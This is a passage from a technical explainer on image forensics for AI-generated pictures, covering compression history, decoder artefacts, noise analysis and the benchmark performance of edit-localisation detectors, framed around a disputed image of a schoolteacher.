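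Google's default format may differ from OpenAI's. In a post on Google's developer forum, a user asked one of the models for an image without naming a format. The request failed with an error about unhandled image/jpeg data, so the output had apparently become a JPEG before it reached the user. One error is weak evidence of a general default, but it is enough reason not to assume PNG.

Other companies resell access to these models and may set their own defaults. Runware's *GPT Image 1* listed JPG as the default for an OpenAI model that returned PNG by default when developers used OpenAI directly. A consumer app built on the same model could also convert the picture before the user downloads it. If the app requests a JPEG and converts it to PNG, the downloaded file has already been through JPEG compression, even if nobody alters it afterwards. The examiner therefore needs samples from the same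 model that came by the same route as the disputed picture.

Such samples can be hard to get once a service closes. OpenAI retired DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3 in May 2026 and shut down GPT Image 1 in October. Google has shut down Imagen, which let developers choose between JPEG and PNG and set a compression level, according to Firebase, Google's platform for app developers. For images from these models, an examiner has to rely on old files and any records the company or developer kept. Those records may be enough, since OpenAI's response to each request includes the output format and size.

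A user can also ask the service itself to edit a picture, and the service returns a new file that has been through no more JPEG saves than the first. OpenAI does not promise that such an edit leaves the rest of the picture unchanged. Its guide advises developers who need part of an image to stay pixel-identical to "composite the approved edit into the original". In the schoolteacher's case, the company may have delivered several versions of the picture in one conversation, and the humiliating one could be the third. An investigator could distinguish it from the first using the company's log, but not using compression tests.

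### What a double-compression test would show

The table lists seven possible histories. It assumes that any second save has a higher quality than the first, because otherwise the trace is often too weak to detect.

| History of the picture | JPEG saves | Result of the test | Altered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PNG, untouched | 0 | No JPEG save | No |
| PNG, converted once to JPEG | 1 | One save everywhere | No |
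| PNG, edited and saved once as JPEG | 1 | One save everywhere | Yes |
| JPEG, untouched | 1 | One save everywhere | No |
| JPEG, re-saved without an edit | 2 | Two saves everywhere | No |
| JPEG with a pasted region, re-saved | 2 | Two saves everywhere except in the pasted region | Yes |
| JPEG, cropped and re-saved | 2 | Two saves everywhere, usually with the old grid out of line | Depends on what the crop removed |

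When the service delivers a PNG, the recompression test gives the same result whether or not the picture was edited. The editor works on pixels that no JPEG save has rounded, and the only JPEG save, made after the edit, compresses old and new pixels alike. Traces of a single save across the whole image are therefore no evidence either way. The test singles out an edited region when the delivered file was a JPEG and the edit was local.

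The one exception for PNGs arises when somebody pastes in an object cut from a JPEG. Once the composite is saved as a JPEG, the object has been through two JPEG saves and its surroundings through one. This could matter in the schoolteacher's case, because a real face pasted into a generated scene would probably come from a photograph on the web, and most of those are JPEGs. But the forger would usually have to resize the face to fit, which defeats the test. A face that an AI tool painted into the scene would have no earlier JPEG compression.

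A JPEG original is also less helpful if the service saved it at very high quality. In libjpeg, every quantisation step is 1 at quality 100, so a second save produces no pattern in the histogram. If OpenAI's default of 100 means libjpeg quality 100, its default JPEGs would behave much like PNGs in these tests. Stronger compression, which developers can choose, would leave better evidence.

Cropping is harder to classify, because it can trim an empty border or cut a person out of the picture. Suppose somebody trims 100 columns of pixels from the left of a JPEG and saves it again. Since 100 is 12 blocks of 8 plus 4 columns, the old grid ends up 4 columns out of line with the new one. An examiner who finds this offset can conclude that somebody probably removed 4, 12, 20 or another such number of columns, but can't tell which. Trimming 104 columns from the left, or any number from the right,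 keeps the grids in line and gives the same result as an ordinary re-save.

The picture's size may reveal a crop that the grid does not. OpenAI's standard sizes, such as 1024 by 1024, are multiples of 16 in width and height, and it requires the same of custom sizes. Cropping 104 columns from a picture 1,024 pixels wide leaves 920, which is not a multiple of 16, so a developer could not have requested that size. This check also works on PNGs, but it cannot distinguish cropping from resizing, and it is useless if a social network has resized the picture.

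An image downloaded from a social network has usually been through at least one more JPEG save than the table shows. Suppose the company proves that it delivered a PNG. If the customer posted that file directly, the network's copy has been saved as a JPEG once. If the customer first converted it to JPEG, with or without editing it, the whole image has been saved twice. The extra save shows only that somebody made a JPEG before posting, which the customer might readily admit.

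An editor may also save an altered JPEG as a PNG, which is the situation in which compatibility testing worked best.

### Decoder patterns that resemble the JPEG grid

Stable Diffusion's original decoder, like those of many other generators, enlarges a compressed internal representation of the image eightfold in each direction. Each position in that representation therefore corresponds roughly to a square of 8 by 8 pixels, and these squares line up with JPEG's blocks because both grids start at the top left corner. If the decoder treats pixels slightly differently depending on where they lie within a square, the image will contain a faint pattern that repeats every 8 pixels, even if it was never saved as a JPEG.

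Enlargement can create such a pattern because it copies values before filtering them. Doubling a row of values a, b, c gives a, a, b, b, c, c. A filter that averages each value with its right-hand neighbour then gives a, (a+b)/2, b, (b+c)/2, c. Every other value is a blend, so the smoothness of the row alternates. Three doublings can leave alternations that repeat every 2, 4 and 8 pixels. A trained decoder uses many filters, which can partly cancel this effect.

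Researchers have found regular traces of this kind in images from generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older type of generator, and similar traces in images from diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion. Uhlenbrock, Cozzolino and Riess (2026) review this work in *Chroma Clues* and caution that the traces can be hard to detect in a single image. Later processing weakens them, and they are easy to filter out deliberately.

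Even a strong decoder pattern should not produce the gaps in coefficient histograms that indicate double compression. Suppose the decoder added the same faint 8-by-8 tile to every block. The cosine transform of a sum is the sum of the transforms, so the tile would add a fixed amount, say 1.3, to a given coefficient in every block. That coefficient's whole histogram would move 1.3 to the right without developing any gaps. In practice the pattern varies with the content, which would blur the histogram slightly. Gaps appear only when something rounds the coefficients, which a decoder does not do.

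Methods that look for block edges in the pixels are more likely to mistake a decoder pattern for a JPEG grid, because the two can have the same period and position. Neural networks trained only on photographs are also more likely to make this mistake, because their training examples contain JPEG grids but no decoder patterns. An examiner can test for this by running the method on untouched PNGs from the same generator. If it reports an earlier JPEG save in them, its result for the disputed picture is unreliable.

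The decoder pattern could also help an examiner detect a local edit in an image that was never saved as a JPEG. If the pattern were strong enough to measure in a PNG, a pasted object would interrupt it, much as it would interrupt a JPEG grid. But an edit that regenerated the whole picture would cover it with a fresh pattern.

Decoders leave another mark that has nothing to do with the 8-pixel grid. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Tail Auxiliary Learning for AI-Generated Image Detection*, measured how much of a picture's variation lies at each level of fineness, averaged over all directions. In photographs the amount falls steadily towards the finest patterns, but in generated pictures it falls and then rises again at the very end. They define the size of this rise as

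Δ = log₁₀ S(1) − min log₁₀ S(ρ)

where S is the strength at fineness ρ, which runs from 0 to 1, and the minimum covers only the finest part of the range. Photographs have a Δ of about zero.

Li and colleagues attribute the rise to the non-linear steps between a decoder's filters. A linear filter can only strengthen or weaken patterns already present, but a non-linear step creates finer ones. For example, squaring a wave produces a wave of twice the frequency, since cos²x = (1 + cos 2x)/2. When they removed the non-linear steps from Stable Diffusion's decoder and passed photographs and random noise through it, the rise almost disappeared. Replacing the trained filters with random ones weakened the rise substantially.

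Photographs passed through an unmodified decoder also acquire the rise, so it indicates that a decoder made the pixels but not whether the picture was altered afterwards. JPEG compression can also weaken the rise, because it discards the finest patterns first. With the sample steps used earlier, saving at quality 50 sets a block's finest coefficient to zero if its magnitude is below about 50, and saving at quality 90 does so if it is below about 10.

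### Compression marks learned in training

Image generators learn from huge collections of pictures, many of them JPEGs, and could in principle learn to imitate compression. Corvi and colleagues reported in 2023 that when the training pictures lack variety, their biases can carry over into the generator's output. A user can also ask for a badly compressed look, and the model may draw smudged edges and visible squares.

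A generator can imitate the look of JPEG compression much more easily than its arithmetic. To pass for a decoded JPEG, a picture needs blocks whose coefficients all lie close to multiples of the right quantisation steps. Suppose a generator aims at these multiples but misses by random, normally distributed errors. If the standard deviation of the errors is a quarter of the step, the coefficient histogram still rises and falls by about 58 per cent around its average. If it is half the step, the variation shrinks to about 1.4 per cent, which the picture's ordinary irregularity would hide. At quality 90 the step for a block's average level is 3, so the standard deviation would have to stay well below 1.5 for the pattern to show.

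Developers also commonly resize and crop pictures before training on them. Resizing changes the width of the JPEG blocks and cropping moves them, so the training images contain block edges at many spacings and positions, and the model is unlikely to learn one fixed grid. A model trained on uncropped JPEGs at their original size would have a better chance of learning one. An examiner who finds visible squares in a generated PNG should therefore check whether the DCT coefficients cluster around multiples of a quantization step. If they do, a real JPEG save at some point is a likelier explanation than the model imitating JPEG artifacts.

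### Format bias in detector datasets

The difference between PNG and JPEG has also misled developers of synthetic-image detectors. Grommelt and colleagues showed in 2024 that GenImage, a large collection for training and testing such detectors, stored its generated images as PNGs and its photographs as JPEGs, and that the two groups differed in size. A detector could therefore score well by labelling every picture without JPEG traces as generated. When the researchers removed the differences in format and size, two standard networks improved by more than 11 percentage points at recognising pictures from generators they had not been trained on.

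This kind of bias would be especially harmful in a dispute over alteration. A biased detector might classify a PNG as generated, then classify the same picture as a photograph after one harmless JPEG save. If it scored regions separately, it could flag an object pasted from a JPEG as a photograph because of its compression history. That might be useful, but the detector could also miss a pasted photograph that had been saved losslessly.

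One remedy is to handle both groups' files the same way, for example by saving the generated pictures as JPEGs with the same range of qualities as the photographs. In 2024, Rajan and colleagues went further and made their generated examples by passing each photograph through a generator's encoder and decoder. The two versions show the same thing at the same size, so they differ mainly in what the decoder did to the pixels. The file format can still reveal which version is generated if the developers save the two differently.

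### HEIF and WebP

Research on double compression has focused on JPEG, and its methods do not transfer directly to newer formats. HEIF, which Apple adopted for iPhone photographs in 2017, usually compresses images with the video standard HEVC. OpenAI's interface does not output HEIF, so if an image from it is now a HEIF file, other software has converted it since delivery.

HEVC transforms blocks from 4 by 4 to 32 by 32 pixels, and the encoder chooses their sizes to suit the content. It also predicts each block from neighbouring pixels and stores only the rounded difference. Re-encoding the picture may change the block sizes and predictions, so the second rounding may apply to different numbers from the first. The regular gaps in a double-compressed JPEG depend on both saves rounding the same coefficients, so they may not appear in a re-encoded HEVC image.

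Furushita (2025), in *Forensic methods for image and video integrity verification*, describes two methods for HEIF. The first adapted the ghost search, which compares a picture with re-encoded copies of itself, but it worked only when the first save had a higher quality than the second. The later method trains a small classifier on how the encoding changes when the picture is encoded again. It does not depend on the quantisation history and was more accurate than earlier methods. Both test whether the whole picture has been encoded twice, which a harmless re-save would also cause. Furushita also notes that HEVC applies smoothing and correction filters after decoding, so repeated saves at identical settings may keep changing the pixels slightly. This could weaken any test that relies on the pixels no longer changing after repeated saves, as happens with JPEGs.

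WebP matters more for generated images because OpenAI delivers it on request. Lossless WebP preserves every pixel, so it is equivalent to PNG in the table. Lossy WebP predicts blocks from their neighbours, transforms the differences in 4 by 4 blocks and smooths the block edges. If somebody edits a lossy WebP and saves it as JPEG, the coefficients have been through only one JPEG save, so a JPEG test will usually give the same result as for an unedited conversion. An examiner would need a test designed for WebP's own rounding, applied to the JPEG's decoded pixels. Block edges that survive WebP's smoothing fall every 4 pixels, so every second one coincides with the JPEG grid. A method that searches for edges could mistake them for traces of an earlier JPEG save.

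## What does combining layers in an editor leave in the pixels?

Flattening discards the layers and masks but keeps most of the layers' fine pixel structure. Where a pasted layer is fully opaque, the editor copies its pixels unchanged, including their noise, any old JPEG grid and any pattern left by resizing. Regions may then differ in these traces, and examiners look for such differences. This method does not require the delivered file to have been a JPEG, so it can expose edits to a generated PNG that recompression tests would miss. The differences are much weaker when both layers come from the same generator.

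An object cut from a JPEG usually keeps its old block grid, which is out of line with the grid of its new surroundings. Partial transparency weakens this trace. Suppose the layer's frequency coefficients lie on multiples of 5. Blending at 90 per cent opacity shrinks them to multiples of 4.5 and adds a tenth of the background's coefficients. If the background's coefficients range over 40 units from block to block, the added amounts range over 4 units, which nearly fills the gaps between the multiples of 4.5.

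### Different noise levels

The noise residual is the faint variation between pixels that remains after subtracting a picture's visible content. In a photograph, it comes largely from the sensor, because light arrives at random. Generated pictures usually have less of it. In *Order within Chaos*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion learn broad structure more readily than fine random variation. The decoder then filters out much of the variation that remains.

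Blending changes the noise in a predictable way. Let σF be the standard deviation of the noise in the upper layer and σB that in the background. If the two are independent, their variances add, each multiplied by the square of its layer's weight:

σC² = α²σF² + (1 − α)²σB²

The table applies this to three composites with soft edges. The numbers are illustrative, in brightness levels on the usual 0–255 scale.

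| Composite | Inside the layer (α = 1) | Middle of the edge (α = 0.5) | Outside (α = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographic layer (noise 4) on a generated background (noise 1) | 4 | 2.1 | 1 |
| Generated layer on a background from the same generator (both noise 1) | 1 | 0.7 | 1 |
| The first composite after adding grain of 4 everywhere | 5.7 | 4.5 | 4.1 |

The middle value in the first row is √(0.25 × 16 + 0.25 × 1), or about 2.1. Noise inside the photographic layer is four times the noise outside, which should be easy to measure. With two generated layers, the noise differs only by a dip at the edge, which a hard-edged mask would remove. Adding grain reduces the photographic layer's noise contrast from 4:1 to about 1.4:1. People often add film grain because they like how it looks, so grain alone is not a sign of concealment.

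Measuring noise is difficult because texture also varies from pixel to pixel. Lyu, Pan and Zhang (2013), in *Exposing Region Splicing Forgeries with Blind Local Noise Estimation*, separate the two using kurtosis, a measure of how strongly values cluster near their average while a few lie far away. Normally distributed noise has a kurtosis of zero. Filters that pick out detail of a particular fineness give a high kurtosis on clean photographs, and roughly the same value K for every filter. Noise of variance σ² lowers it. If a filter's output has variance s², its kurtosis becomes

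k = K · ((s² − σ²) / s²)²

For example, if K = 9, s² = 12 and k = 4, then σ² is 4 and the noise level is 2. One filter is not enough to find both unknowns, K and σ, but several filters together are, because K and σ are the same for all of them. The program repeats the calculation around every pixel to produce a map of noise levels.

This works on any file format. But Lyu and colleagues showed that K is constant using 200 photographs with little camera noise, so an examiner would have to check that it is also constant in images from the generator in question.

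Noise also changes with brightness, so expecting the same noise level across a whole picture can make a dark coat look pasted in against a bright sky. Gardella, Musé and colleagues (2024), in *Image Forgery Detection Based on Noise Inspection*, therefore compare only blocks of similar brightness. Their program, Noisesniffer, takes the smoothest tenth of the 3-by-3 blocks at each brightness and marks the half of these that vary least. In an unedited picture, the marked blocks should be scattered at random among the smooth ones, so a cluster suggests a region with too little noise.

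The program multiplies the probability that chance would produce a cluster by the number of regions it might have tested. In a picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels divided into cells of 100 by 100, the multiplier for a single cell is about 58,000. If a cell contains 20 independent smooth blocks and all 20 are marked, the expected number of such chance clusters is 0.06, so the program reports the cell. If only 15 are marked, the expected number is about 1,200, so the program does not report it.

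Noisesniffer looks only for regions with too little noise. It could find a smooth AI-generated patch in a photograph, but by design it misses a region with more noise than its surroundings, such as a photographed face in a generated scene. It also gives false alarms on naturally flat areas in heavily textured pictures.

False alarms of this sort affect noise methods generally. For example, a generated portrait with a blurred background has a detailed figure in front of a smooth area, as a composite might. Böhme and Kirchner wrote in 2016 that they knew of no detector that reliably separated pasted regions from ordinary differences between parts of an authentic image. Testing would show how much detectors have improved since then, but the ambiguity remains.

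### Patterns from scaling and rotating

Pasted objects rarely fit, so people scale or rotate them. The software then calculates values for positions where the original had no pixels, usually by averaging neighbouring pixels. Enlarging a row of pixels with values 10, 20, 14 to twice its size gives 10, 15, 20, 17, 14, where every second value is the average of the two beside it. Enlarging a row by a quarter places the new pixels at positions 0, 0.8, 1.6, 2.4 and 3.2 on the old scale. The next falls at 4, on an old pixel, so the pattern repeats every five pixels.

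The noise changes at the same interval because, as the blending formula shows, averaging pixels reduces their noise. An average of two pixels with independent noise of 1 has noise of about 0.7, so the noise along a row enlarged to twice its length alternates between 1 and 0.7.

A detector can find this regularity without knowing the scale factor. It predicts each pixel from its neighbours and records the error r. Interpolated pixels are easier to predict, so their errors are smaller. The detector turns each error into a score proportional to

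exp(−r² / 2σ²)

where σ² is now the variance of the errors across the picture. It then uses a Fourier transform to look for regular repetition in the map of scores. In Böhme and Kirchner's example, a region rotated by 30 degrees produces sharp peaks, while the untouched part has only the weaker peaks that JPEG blocks cause.

*Exposing digital forgeries by detecting traces of re-sampling* (Popescu and Farid, 2005) showed that resampling traces could be detected in uncompressed and lightly compressed images. JPEG blocks interfered with early detectors because the blocks, like resampling traces, repeat regularly. *Boosting Image Forgery Detection using Resampling Features and Copy-move analysis* (2018) reports that a later method worked at very low JPEG qualities but was best at detecting enlargement.

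Forgers may shrink images more often than they enlarge them, because a photograph from the web often has more pixels than they need. Strong shrinking leaves little trace, because neighbouring pixels in the result are computed from different original pixels. Rotating by 90 degrees only moves pixels, so it leaves no interpolation pattern.

A generator's decoder also upsamples, so a resampling detector might flag an untouched generated image as enlarged. An examiner should therefore look for a region whose resampling pattern differs from the rest of the image.

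### Blended edges

With a hard-edged mask, the noise and any repeating pattern change abruptly from one pixel to the next. With feathering, they change gradually, and the noise dips in between. If both layers have the same noise level and α falls evenly from 1 to 0, the noise across the band averages about 0.8 of that level. An 800-pixel outline with a 10-pixel feather contains 8,000 pixels, which would be enough to measure this dip on a plain surface. However, the content usually changes most at an outline, and those changes hide the dip.

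Detectors are also weakest near the boundary between layers. *Noiseprint* (Cozzolino and Verdoliva, 2018) left pixels near the boundary out of its scoring because every method was very unreliable on them. This is a problem for composites of two pictures from the same generator, where the boundary may be the only place with a measurable difference in noise.

AI tools that edit the internal code can leave a different mark at the boundary of the edit. Wang and colleagues argue that the sudden switch between old and new code disturbs the relations between neighbouring pixels and raises variation along the boundary. In principle, a dip in variation there would suggest that someone blended finished pixels, and a rise would suggest that a model edited the code.

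### What changes when the base is generated

Some of the strongest evidence in photographs comes from the camera's sensor. An examiner averages the noise residuals of many pictures from the same camera, so that random noise cancels out and the sensor's fixed pattern remains. The examiner then compares this pattern with the suspect picture block by block, and blocks that do not match may have been replaced. In Böhme and Kirchner's example, a region copied, rotated and pasted back shows up as a dark patch in the comparison.

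A generated base has no sensor pattern for this comparison and no colour-filter traces. Most cameras measure only one colour at each pixel and calculate the other two from neighbouring pixels, which leaves these traces as regular dependencies between pixels. The absence of these traces can show that a picture did not come from a camera, but both sides in the schoolteacher's dispute already accept that.

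The decoder may provide a substitute. According to Boato, Montibeller and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Guess, Escalate*, every camera and every generator leaves its own low-level pattern, which often appears as peaks in the spectrum of the noise residual. Much as with a camera, an examiner could average the residuals of many unaltered pictures from one generator, then look for blocks of the disputed picture that don't match the average. But Boato and colleagues warn that resizing and recompression easily disrupt traditional tests of this kind.

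A decoder pattern identifies a model, whereas a sensor pattern identifies one device. An object pasted in from another image by the same generator therefore has the same pattern as the rest of the picture, though probably out of alignment with it. If the pattern repeats every 8 pixels in both directions, the object lines up by chance 1 time in 64, as with the JPEG grid.

A pasted photograph can also introduce camera traces. If the police had the phone that took a picture of the schoolteacher, they could test whether the face in the disputed image contained that phone's sensor pattern. A match would be strong evidence that somebody pasted in a real photograph, because a generator redraws the pixels of any photograph it is given. The test is unlikely to work if the face is small or has been resized. Colour-filter traces are even more fragile. They consist of very fine detail, which JPEG compression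 removes (*Non-Semantic Evaluation of Image Forensics Tools*, 2021), so a photograph downloaded from the web may already have lost them.

Detectors designed for AI edits to photographs may get such a picture backwards. Wang and colleagues' detector measures how much each pixel p differs from its eight neighbours q:

L(p) = average over q of tanh( ‖I(p) − I(q)‖² / τ² )

Here I is a pixel's colour, τ sets the sensitivity, and the tanh function caps large differences so that visible outlines do not dominate the result. The method assumes that the genuine part of the picture has sensor noise and the generated part is smoother. In a generated scene with a photographed face added, the edited region is the noisy one, so the detector could mark the background instead of the face.

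Compositing may also happen before the image is delivered. An app developer who follows OpenAI's advice to composite an approved edit into the original will deliver an image with these traces, even if nobody alters it afterwards. To rule this out, the examiner needs to know what the app does with the model's output.

### Edits that add no foreign layer

An opaque stroke from a plain brush has no noise, and a half-transparent one halves the noise beneath it. Detectors that measure local noise can look for this kind of airbrushing as well as for pasted objects, as *On the Effectiveness of Image Manipulation Detection* (2023) describes. The trace is clearest on textured surfaces. On a generated cartoon with flat colours, the paint may look no different from its surroundings. Blurring also lowers the noise, while sharpening raises it. Replacing each pixel with the average of a 3-by-3 square cuts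 independent noise to a third.

Cloning copies one part of a picture over another, for example to cover an object with nearby grass. The noise level stays the same, so Lyu and colleagues leave cloning out of their method. The duplicate itself is a better clue. A picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels contains about a million overlapping blocks of 16 by 16, or some 500 billion pairs, so programs sort the blocks or search them at random instead of comparing every pair. If the editor rotated or compressed the copy, the programs compare features that such changes hardly affect.

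Programs report cloning only when many matching blocks are the same distance and direction apart, but repeated content, such as identical windows or roof tiles, can meet that condition without any cloning. An exact match of textured blocks in a lossless file is much stronger evidence, since a generator is unlikely to produce the same fine variation twice. The decoder pattern might also show which region is the copy, because the copy's pattern would usually be misaligned with the pattern around it.

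Changing colour or tone leaves gaps in the histogram of pixel values, which resemble those from double compression because both come from rounding twice. Multiplying brightness by 1.2 turns the values 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 into 0, 1, 2, 4, 5 and 6 after rounding, so no pixel has the value 3, 9, 15 or any sixth value after that. This brightening also multiplies the noise by 1.2. Darkening instead puts two old values into one new one. If the gaps appear only in one region, somebody probably adjusted that region separately. JPEG compression smooths the histogram and can hide the gaps, although a small change in noise may survive.

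Erasing something leaves only the traces of what replaces it. A fill that copies nearby material produces duplicates. An AI fill, such as those Jason Allen used on his prize-winning picture, is harder to find because its noise may resemble that of the generated surroundings. If the tool uses a different decoder, the decoder's pattern changes inside the filled area. If it uses the same decoder, only the pattern's alignment and the blended edge can differ, and both may match when the tool works on the whole picture at its original position. A tool that redraws every pixel leaves no original region to compare.

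### Learned fingerprints

All these tests look for a trace described in advance. Cozzolino and Verdoliva instead trained a neural network to find whatever distinguishes one camera model from another. They started with a network that extracts noise from pictures and showed it small patches from many cameras. Training pushed the network's outputs together for patches from the same camera model and the same position in the frame, and apart for all other pairs. The patches show different scenes, so the network learns to ignore the content.

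The rule can be written as a probability. Let d(i, j) be the squared distance between the outputs for patches i and j. The probability that j is a partner of i is

p(j) = e^(−d(i, j)) / (sum of e^(−d(i, k)) over all other patches k)

and training raises the total probability of the true partners. With one partner at a distance of 1 and one stranger at a distance of 3, for example, the partner gets 0.88.

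The JPEG grid and the colour filters repeat at fixed intervals, so moving or rotating a region changes its fingerprint, called a noiseprint. To find an edit, a second program divides the fingerprint into two groups with different statistics.

The map does not show which group of pixels is the original. Cozzolino and Verdoliva scored each map both as it was and inverted, and kept the better result, but an examiner who does not already know the answer cannot do that. A clear outline around the schoolteacher's face would suggest two sources, but the examiner would need other evidence to tell which was added to which.

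Guillaro, Cozzolino and colleagues (2022) extended the training to editing history in *TruFor*. They put photographs from 1,475 camera models through 512 combinations of resizing, compression and changes to brightness and contrast. Two patches now count as a match only if they also share the same editing history. This makes the fingerprint sensitive to pasted objects that were scaled or compressed differently from their surroundings. In one example, it clearly shows a misaligned JPEG grid inside the pasted area.

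TruFor gives a second network both this fingerprint and the picture itself, because visible content helps to outline an object. The network produces a map a of how anomalous each pixel looks, from 0 to 1. A further part learns where that map can be trusted. Its training target is

t = (1 − g)(1 − a) + g · a

where g is 1 for edited pixels and 0 for untouched ones. An untouched pixel with an anomaly of 0.9 has a target of 0.1, so the network learns to distrust such alarms. TruFor then calculates a score for the whole picture, giving less weight to the doubtful areas. The confidence map is usually dark along the boundaries of real edits, and very uniform regions can mislead it into doubting a correct result.

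Guillaro and colleagues say that TruFor cannot detect fully generated images. It looks for regions that differ from the rest, and a fully generated image may have none. This limitation does not matter when checking for alterations, because an untouched generated image should produce an empty anomaly map. However, TruFor's fingerprint network was trained only on photographs, so it may respond unpredictably to the pattern left by an image generator's decoder, or treat smooth generated areas as anomalies. What it learned about resizing and compression is more likely to carry over to generated images.

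A company that runs an image generator could train a network in the same way, using its own output instead of camera images. Two patches would count as a match if they came from the same decoder and the same position and had been through the same processing. Each new version of the decoder might need its own examples. The network would still treat a region as matching if it came from the same generator and had the same alignment and processing.

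## How well do current detectors find edited regions?

Localisation methods mark the pixels they classify as edited. On photographs, they work well if the editing tool changed only the edited region, but usually fail if it redrew the whole picture. *TGIF2* (Mareen, Karageorgiou and colleagues, 2026) measures the difference with a benchmark that separates the two cases.

The edited images came from 3,124 Flickr photographs. AI models redrew part of each one, usually replacing an object with a new one of the same kind, such as one cat with another. In other versions, they filled a randomly placed rectangle. The models were Stable Diffusion 2, its successor SDXL, Adobe Firefly (which runs inside Photoshop) and three versions of the newer FLUX.1. Repeating each edit with different random starting noise produced 271,788 edited images.

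Most of the edits exist in two versions, one fully regenerated and one spliced into the original photograph. Photoshop splices automatically, so Firefly's edits exist only in spliced form. SDXL's edits exist only in regenerated form because the model shifted the colours so much that a spliced region stood out.

The researchers then ran eight localisation methods on a tenth of the images they had set aside for testing. The table gives average F1 scores, where 1 is a perfect match.

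| Method | Spliced edits | Fully regenerated edits |
|---|---|---|
| CAT-Net | 0.89 | 0.02 |
| TruFor | 0.75 | 0.14 |
| MMFusion | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Best of the other five | 0.18 | 0.13 |

The two columns cover slightly different sets of generators, but the gap also appears with a single generator. When Stable Diffusion 2 replaced objects, CAT-Net scored 0.89 on the spliced versions and 0.04 on the regenerated ones.

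Mareen and colleagues averaged these scores over edited images only, so the scores do not show how often a method marks part of an unedited image. An examiner would need to know this before treating a marked patch as evidence.

The tests on random rectangles showed that some methods rely partly on visible objects. CAT-Net scored slightly higher on rectangles (0.92) than on objects (0.87), but on edits by one version of FLUX.1, TruFor fell from 0.73 on objects to 0.58 on rectangles, and MMFusion fell from 0.59 to 0.45. The lower scores are probably the better guide for an edit such as Jason Allen's repainted patch of sky, which has no object to outline.

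### Why full regeneration defeats these methods

CAT-Net's high score depends on JPEG compression. *Learning JPEG Compression Artifacts for Image Manipulation Detection and Localization* introduces the network, which processes pixels in one half and frequency coefficients in the other. An ordinary image network cannot make much use of coefficients because it treats every position alike, while a coefficient's meaning depends on its place in the 8-by-8 block. CAT-Net therefore converts each coefficient into 21 yes-or-no entries, one for each absolute value from 0 to 20, and counts anything larger as 20. Its first filters combine only entries eight positions apart, which belong to the same frequency in neighbouring blocks. This lets the network learn the gaps that double compression leaves in the coefficient histogram while keeping track of where in the picture they occur.

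The designers first trained this half of the network on about a million JPEGs, each saved once or twice. It told the two kinds apart with 94 per cent accuracy. Four other networks that received only pixels labelled every image as saved once.

If a file is not a JPEG, CAT-Net calculates the DCT coefficients from the pixels and treats every quantisation step as 1. It can still detect a JPEG save made before the edit, which is probably what it does with TGIF2's spliced images. Their source photographs come from Flickr, which normally serves JPEGs, so the coefficients outside the edit lie close to multiples of the old quantisation steps, while the newly generated pixels lack this pattern. TruFor, whose learned fingerprint reflects camera model and editing history, can use this difference and also the difference in noise.

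Full regeneration removes this contrast because the decoder redraws every pixel. Fidelity scores in *TGIF2* imply that two of the FLUX.1 versions changed pixels outside the edit by about 6 brightness levels (root mean square), and that Stable Diffusion 2 changed them by about 11. The cosine transform preserves the total squared error, so if the errors are spread evenly over the frequencies, each coefficient in the FLUX.1 images also changes by about 6. At JPEG quality 90, the rounding steps for broad patterns are only 2 or 3, so errors of that size blur the clusters completely.

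Chat-based tools often edit pictures by regenerating them in full, according to *Detecting Localized Deepfakes* (Pandolfini, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025). This removes the camera's noise and gives the edited region and its surroundings the same recent processing history.

### Retraining on regenerated images

A network can still learn to find edits in regenerated pictures if its training includes them. Mareen and colleagues retrained MMFusion, which combines several forensic signals, on regenerated edits from all the generators used. Its average F1 score on such edits rose from 0.13 to 0.74. TruFor also improved, with scores for object edits ranging from 0.49 on Stable Diffusion 2 to 0.87 on the fastest version of FLUX.1.

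Some trace of the edit must therefore remain. The same decoder produced the whole image, but the model created the masked region from noise and reconstructed the rest from the photograph, so the two areas may differ statistically. The researchers did not identify the trace. They checked whether visual quality explained why FLUX.1's edits were easier to find, and found only weak correlations between quality and detection.

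The gains did not carry over well from one generator to another. The researchers measured this with a stricter score, intersection over union, which divides the correctly marked area by the area that is marked, edited or both. If an edit covers 10,000 pixels and a method marks 9,000 of them plus 1,000 others, the F1 score is 0.90, but the intersection over union is 9,000/11,000, or 0.82. After training only on objects replaced by FLUX.1, MMFusion scored between 0.69 and 0.83 on new edits of that kind, but 0.14 on SDXL's edits and 0.07 on Stable Diffusion 2's. An examiner who does not know which tool made an edit cannot choose the right version of the detector.

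Training only on replaced objects also biased the methods toward marking objects. In one test picture, Stable Diffusion 2 had redrawn a rectangle in the background, visibly changing a sign, but the retrained TruFor marked a tennis racket instead. Adding random rectangles to the training images corrected much of this bias. MMFusion's score rose from 0.42 to 0.70 on random rectangles and from 0.55 to 0.62 on objects.

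Localisation methods can also struggle with spliced edits from unfamiliar tools. In *EDGER*, Le-Phan, Le and colleagues (2026) trained several methods on spliced images from an earlier version of the benchmark, then tested them on 3,043 spliced images made with other tools. The test images ranged from about 100,000 to over 100 million pixels. CAT-Net had an intersection over union of 0.35 on whole images. This is not comparable with its score in *TGIF2*, because the *EDGER* team trained the network themselves on one narrow collection.

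Their own method reached 0.59 by combining two detectors. One looks for irregularities along the boundary of an edit. The other is a classifier trained to recognise fully regenerated images, which the method applies to overlapping windows of the picture to find patches that look generated. In a picture that was generated from the start, this classifier would probably flag every window, edited or not. Le-Phan and colleagues left fully regenerated edits out of their test because generative noise covers the whole image, which makes the edited region hard to define.

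### Recompression and AI enlargement

The high scores on spliced edits apply to files that were not compressed after editing. For *TGIF*, the forerunner of *TGIF2*, Mareen, Karageorgiou and colleagues (2024) also saved the edited images as JPEG and WebP at two quality settings. The table gives F1 scores for spliced edits made with Stable Diffusion 2.

| Method | No further compression | JPEG, 80 | JPEG, 60 | WebP, 80 | WebP, 60 |
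|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAT-Net | 0.87 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| TruFor | 0.83 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| MMFusion | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.19 |

At a quality setting of 80, WebP hurt TruFor and MMFusion more than JPEG did. CAT-Net did slightly better on WebP than on JPEG but was close to useless on both. The same setting does not produce the same amount of compression in the two formats, so the table is not enough to conclude that WebP is inherently more destructive. Double compression could explain CAT-Net's collapse if Flickr had saved the photographs at a higher quality than 80, because a coarser second save hides traces of the first.

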